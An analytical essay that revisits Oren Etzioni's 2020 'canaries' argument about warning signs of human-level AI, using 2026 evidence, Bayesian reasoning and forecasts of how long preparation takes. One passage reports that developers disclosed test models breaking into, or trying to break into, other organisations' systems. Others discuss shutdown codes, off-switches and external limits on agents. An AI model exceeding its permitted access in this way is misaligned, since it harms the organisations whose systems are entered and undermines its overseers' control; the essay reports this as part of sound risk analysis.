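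Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), in *TasteVal*, tested more directly how well a model chooses experiments. They gave Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The researchers compared it with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

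This is the best evidence that the canary is collapsing. Choosing the next experiment means deciding what one needs to learn, and Etzioni thought machines could not even remotely replicate that. Jaffe and Sherburn still chose the eight problems, but this weakens the evidence less than it seems to, because an expert who joins a laboratory also starts with problems that other people consider important.

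In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading work is closer to formulating a problem than completing an assigned task is. But people supervised Claude, and Anthropic set the overall goal of building better models. The figure also doesn't separate projects Claude proposed from projects someone gave it to run.

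The year's most famous achievement is weaker evidence for this canary. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Claude started with both a goal and a measure of success, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859 and a computer could check whether a proposed proof was correct.

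The proof answers half of Etzioni's complaint about AlphaGo, which was that people had framed the problem and designed the solution. People also framed the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had a solution to give Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

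### Has this canary collapsed?

This canary has partly collapsed. Machines can now label data and write loss functions, as Etzioni required. They can also decide what to learn next when given a broader aim, at least in AI research. They don't yet do all of this reliably. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. People still decide the purpose of most of the research.

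That last point matters more if the canary requires a machine to have its own motive. Etzioni's teenager has one, but Etzioni had argued since 2014 that intelligence and autonomy are different. By that reasoning, a machine could be excellent at formulating learning problems without wanting anything. If the canary requires a motive, it is partly a test of autonomy, and machines could still fail it long after they had become better researchers than people. Even the teenager doesn't choose everything there is to learn, because the state decides what a driver must be able to do. Parallel parking, for example, may be on the teenager's list because it will be on the driving test.

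A sharper definition would leave out the motive. Researchers could give an agent a broad aim, such as better flood forecasts, and a budget, but no dataset, labels or measure of success. The canary would collapse when the agent formulated learning problems as useful as those of good human researchers, across many fields and without anyone fixing them along the way. *TasteVal* comes close to this within AI research, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the same in hydrology or medicine, where good data may be expensive and an experiment may take years.

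Etzioni wrote in 2020 that this canary did not "appear to be anywhere close to dying", and his LessWrong critic thought it would probably survive another ten years. The critic also thought that once AI could converse and formulate its own learning problems impressively, human-level AI would probably be very close. Less than seven years later, machines do much of what both of them thought was far off.

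## Was it safe to wait for the warning signs?

Waiting was a gamble, and in 2020 nobody knew the odds well enough to call it safe. Etzioni never laid out his case for waiting as a formal argument, but it needs four premises:

1. No canary is close to collapse, so human-level AI is far off.
2. At least one canary will collapse before human-level AI arrives.
3. There will then be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.
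4. Preparing any sooner relies on a version of Pascal's wager, and it distracts people from harms that AI already causes.

Aryeh Englander shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 February 2020, in a post titled *New article from Oren Etzioni*. One reader replied that the weak point was Etzioni's promise of ample time. The reader argued that a real chance of having too little time is already a real risk, and so a reason to prepare before any canary collapses.

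### Did human-level AI only look far away?

Etzioni was right that no canary had collapsed by February 2020, but his conclusion that human-level AI was far off was a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already criticized forecasts of this kind in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

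Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge how far off an advance is by how hard it would be to achieve with the tools they have. But tools improve, and he estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

He also describes a conference panel where most of the eminent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas. The Winograd forecast seems to have held, but it was very little help in predicting the third year, and the system from Etzioni's own institute passed 90% about a year after the two years were up.

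Etzioni could fairly answer that Yudkowsky chose examples that suited his argument. People also said that flight was decades away when it really was, as Yudkowsky admits, and Fermi's mistake about uranium is no evidence that AGI is close. But Yudkowsky claims only that an expert who can't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is weak evidence either way. Etzioni's essay gave no hint that one of its canaries would collapse in about three years.

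### How much does a surviving canary show?

The canaries were supposed to be better evidence than an expert's feeling. Bayes' rule shows how much better, once one has estimated how often a canary would collapse in each case. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the canary, that human-level AI is near (within ten years, say). Let *a* be the chance that the canary would have collapsed by now if human-level AI is near, and *b* the chance that it would have collapsed anyway. Then

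P(near, given a collapse) = *pa* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

P(near, given no collapse) = *p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

The numbers below are only illustrative. In every row *p* is 10%, and *b* is 10% for each canary.

| Canaries watched | *a* | Chance that human-level AI is near, after a collapse | The same, after no collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| One | 40% | 31% | 7% |
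| Four | 40% each | 22% after at least one collapse | 2% |

If a canary would collapse in 90% of the cases where human-level AI is near, its survival is very reassuring. If it would collapse in only 40% of them, its survival lowers the probability that human-level AI is near from 10% to about 7%, which should change hardly anyone's plans.

There is good reason to think that some of Etzioni's canaries are of the 40% kind, because human-level AI might arrive without triggering them first. In late 2026, AI proves famous theorems while driverless cars still go past stopped school buses, so the driving canary could easily give no warning until very late.

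The bottom row is Etzioni's best defence. He named four canaries and needed only one to collapse, so the four together would fail to warn far less often than any one alone. But four canaries give more false alarms, which is why a collapse raises the probability to only 22%. The row also overstates how well his list works, because it assumes that the canaries collapse independently. An AI doctor has to converse, so anything that delays progress on conversation would delay the doctor too.

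### Choosing canaries from a map

All of this depends on which achievements actually come before human-level AI, and Etzioni relied on his own judgement to identify them. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), which cites his essay as an earlier use of the metaphor, sets out a procedure for identifying them instead.

To identify milestones on the way to human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers what their methods can't do and psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking the machine-learning researchers for milestones directly, since that is outside their expertise. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, along with any bottleneck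 that blocks progress toward something important.

To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts, from computer science to neuroscience, said what was keeping machine learning from human-level AI. They arrived at three candidates:

- forming separate, abstract concepts, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned before
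- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions

The two of them drew the arrows themselves, so the example illustrates the procedure but doesn't report what a group of experts would conclude.

Driving is a poor canary by this standard because driving as well as a person requires many other advances, and few other advances depend on it. Formulating learning problems is a much better one, because a machine that can do it can help with research on everything else. Etzioni's list does have one advantage, which is that outsiders can check it. They can watch a taxi drive into a closed lane, whereas deciding whether a model has flexible memory might take a research project.

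Cremer and Whittlestone also draw a different lesson about timing, which is that canaries should immediately direct the attention of regulators and the public. They would rather accept some false alarms than miss a real one. They acknowledge that their method assumes a time lag between milestones, and that very rapid progress could follow some canaries.

### Would people act on the warning?

People can see a warning sign and still not act on it. Yudkowsky takes the fire alarm in his title from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it,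 so nobody feels foolish for walking out. He expected progress in AI to produce only signs like the smoke, which somebody could always explain away.

Etzioni's list was an attempt to build the alarm. The best support for it comes from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they did drills as children. Canaries might work the same way if governments and companies agreed beforehand exactly what would count as a canary collapsing and what each of them would then do. But Etzioni left the thresholds vague and didn't say who should respond. Yudkowsky had also predicted that if someone proposed an alarm, the next person would propose a completely different one, as Cremer and Whittlestone did a year after Etzioni.

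By late 2026, there were many possible signs of danger from AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes September as a month when safety concerns took over public debate about AI, which by Sinha's count has happened at least once a year since 2023. The triggers were a security incident and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, neither of which was on Etzioni's list. That month, President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha thinks such language misleads people about what the systems are. Yudkowsky doubted that it would become easier to talk about the danger without looking foolish. It has become much easier, but people still don't agree on whether the danger is real.

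### Was there ample time?

Even a warning that everyone believes can come too late. Waiting for the canary to collapse works only if preparing takes no longer than the time left before artificial general intelligence arrives. If preparing takes longer than that, starting before the collapse makes the difference as long as the head start covers the shortfall.

Etzioni could object that early work is inefficient because nobody knows yet what human-level AI will look like. If a year of early work is worth only a fifth of a year's work after the collapse, starting nine years early would gain less than two years. That is a reason to spend less at the beginning, but the gain could still matter a great deal if *W* and *P* are close.

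The LessWrong critic thought that Etzioni had contradicted himself by treating the canaries as signs that human-level AI is close while promising plenty of time after one collapses. Any warning sign has this problem, because the earlier it comes, the more time it leaves but the easier it is to dismiss. A commenter on the same post added that some preparation can't wait for a warning sign, because knowing which approaches to AGI can be made safe is useful only well before AGI is close.

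If the conversation canary collapsed in March 2023, the warning time started then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, according to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). That would be about four to five years of warning. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, or about 17 years of warning.

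Full automation is harder to achieve than replacing AI researchers, but that explains only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Etzioni thought that society would use the time to design off-switches and identify red lines. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code that requires its models to accept shutdown, but THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the company was not yet using the draft in training. Red lines have taken longer. In November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two more years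 to write them. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

If red lines for human-level AI also took 15 years, starting in March 2023, they would be ready in 2038. That is soon enough by Erdil's median forecast but about a decade too late by the AI Futures Project's. Weapons may be an unusually slow case because armies want to keep their options open, but governments and companies have strong reasons to do the same with AI.

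Etzioni's best reply is that the necessary safeguards are simpler than his critics think. In an August 2026 column for GeekWire, he argues for "bounded autonomy", limiting what an AI agent can reach instead of trying to control its goals. Software outside the model enforces the limits, as a circuit breaker cuts the power without knowing what caused the surge. If people react too slowly to stop an agent, the limits can work automatically, as trading limits do on stock exchanges. He doesn't trust alignment, the attempt to give AI the right goals, because even a model that behaved properly 99.9% of the time would commit thousands of violations if it performed millions of tasks a day.

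If Etzioni is right, engineers could have good safeguards long before anyone solves alignment, and preparation could be quick. But he wrote the column after several AI developers had disclosed that models they were testing had broken into, or tried to break into, other organisations' systems. Getting everyone to install a safeguard properly, such as a circuit breaker, also takes longer than learning how to build it.

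Others expect preparation to take much longer. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that more than a decade of research has left the basic problem unsolved, and that no amount of investment is likely to solve it in the foreseeable future. If so, starting earlier would not have been enough either, and the remaining option is to make *W* longer by slowing AI down. In July Democracy Now! quoted a statement whose signers thought society "may need the option to buy time" for security and oversight, which suggests they were not confident of having ample time.

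### Pascal's wager and present harms

Etzioni also had to explain why society shouldn't prepare early just in case. He took Bostrom to be arguing that some outcomes are so terrible that their probability hardly matters, and compared this to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument for acting as if God exists because the alternative might be eternal hell. Etzioni rightly objected that the threat of infinite harm can justify contradictory actions, since one could just as well imagine a god who sends people to hell for every Christian act.

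The LessWrong critic replied that the case for preparing involves neither infinite losses nor tiny probabilities. People wear seat belts and insure their houses, even though the chance of a crash on a given day or damage to the house in a given year is much lower than the chance the critic gave to human-level AI arriving soon. Most of the Fellows who replied to Etzioni's own poll expected superintelligence eventually, which also makes the comparison with Pascal hard to defend.

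A better version of Etzioni's argument would be about how much early work achieves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is near, a 20% chance that no canary gives enough warning, and a 1% chance that early work then prevents a disaster. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.02%, or one in 5,000. That is small, but people take precautions against risks of that size to their homes, and losing a civilization would be far worse. The result would support Etzioni's argument only if one of the figures were far lower, and he gave no argument that any of them was.

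In early 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, the critic also compared waiting for canaries to refusing to fund the US Centers for Disease Control until a local epidemic breaks out. Etzioni could answer that health agencies know what to prepare because they have dealt with epidemics before, whereas nobody has dealt with human-level AI. This lack of experience makes early preparation less efficient, but it also makes it riskier to assume that preparation will be quick.

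Etzioni also complained that such fears distracted people from working on AI's effect on jobs and on discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. In 2017 Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major AI research groups would go on dismissing the danger in favour of "respectable concerns" such as biased loan-approval systems. The prediction was accurate, though it doesn't show that Etzioni was wrong, because attention and money are limited and biased credit scores do harm. But the two kinds of work overlap more than Etzioni acknowledged. The limits on access that he now recommends would protect a company from a careless agent today and make a more capable one easier to contain later.

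### Etzioni's views in 2026

Etzioni still doesn't think AI is anything like a person. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), a forum transcript, he said that AI systems were "still tools" without a will of their own, though perhaps difficult to control. Early in 2026 he rejected Microsoft AI chief executive Mustafa Suleyman's idea that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species. "Power tools, but still tools working on our behalf", he told GeekWire. He also said that "artificial reliability" was still some way off. An agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

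Unreliability is a reason to doubt that human-level AI has arrived, but also a reason to want safeguards now. Etzioni makes this case in his August column. He writes that "none of this requires superintelligence", referring to the harm that an agent can do while pursuing its goal. He also recalls calling for an "impregnable 'off switch'" in the New York Times in 2017. That was three years before he wrote that there would be ample time to design one after a canary collapsed.

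In October Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, whose book he had treated as speculation in 2020. He writes in *Etzioni on AI* (2026) that they agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that corporate self-regulation won't work. Governments would then have to regulate the companies, and passing and enforcing a law usually takes longer than designing a switch. Etzioni's current position therefore implies a longer preparation time than his 2020 essay did.
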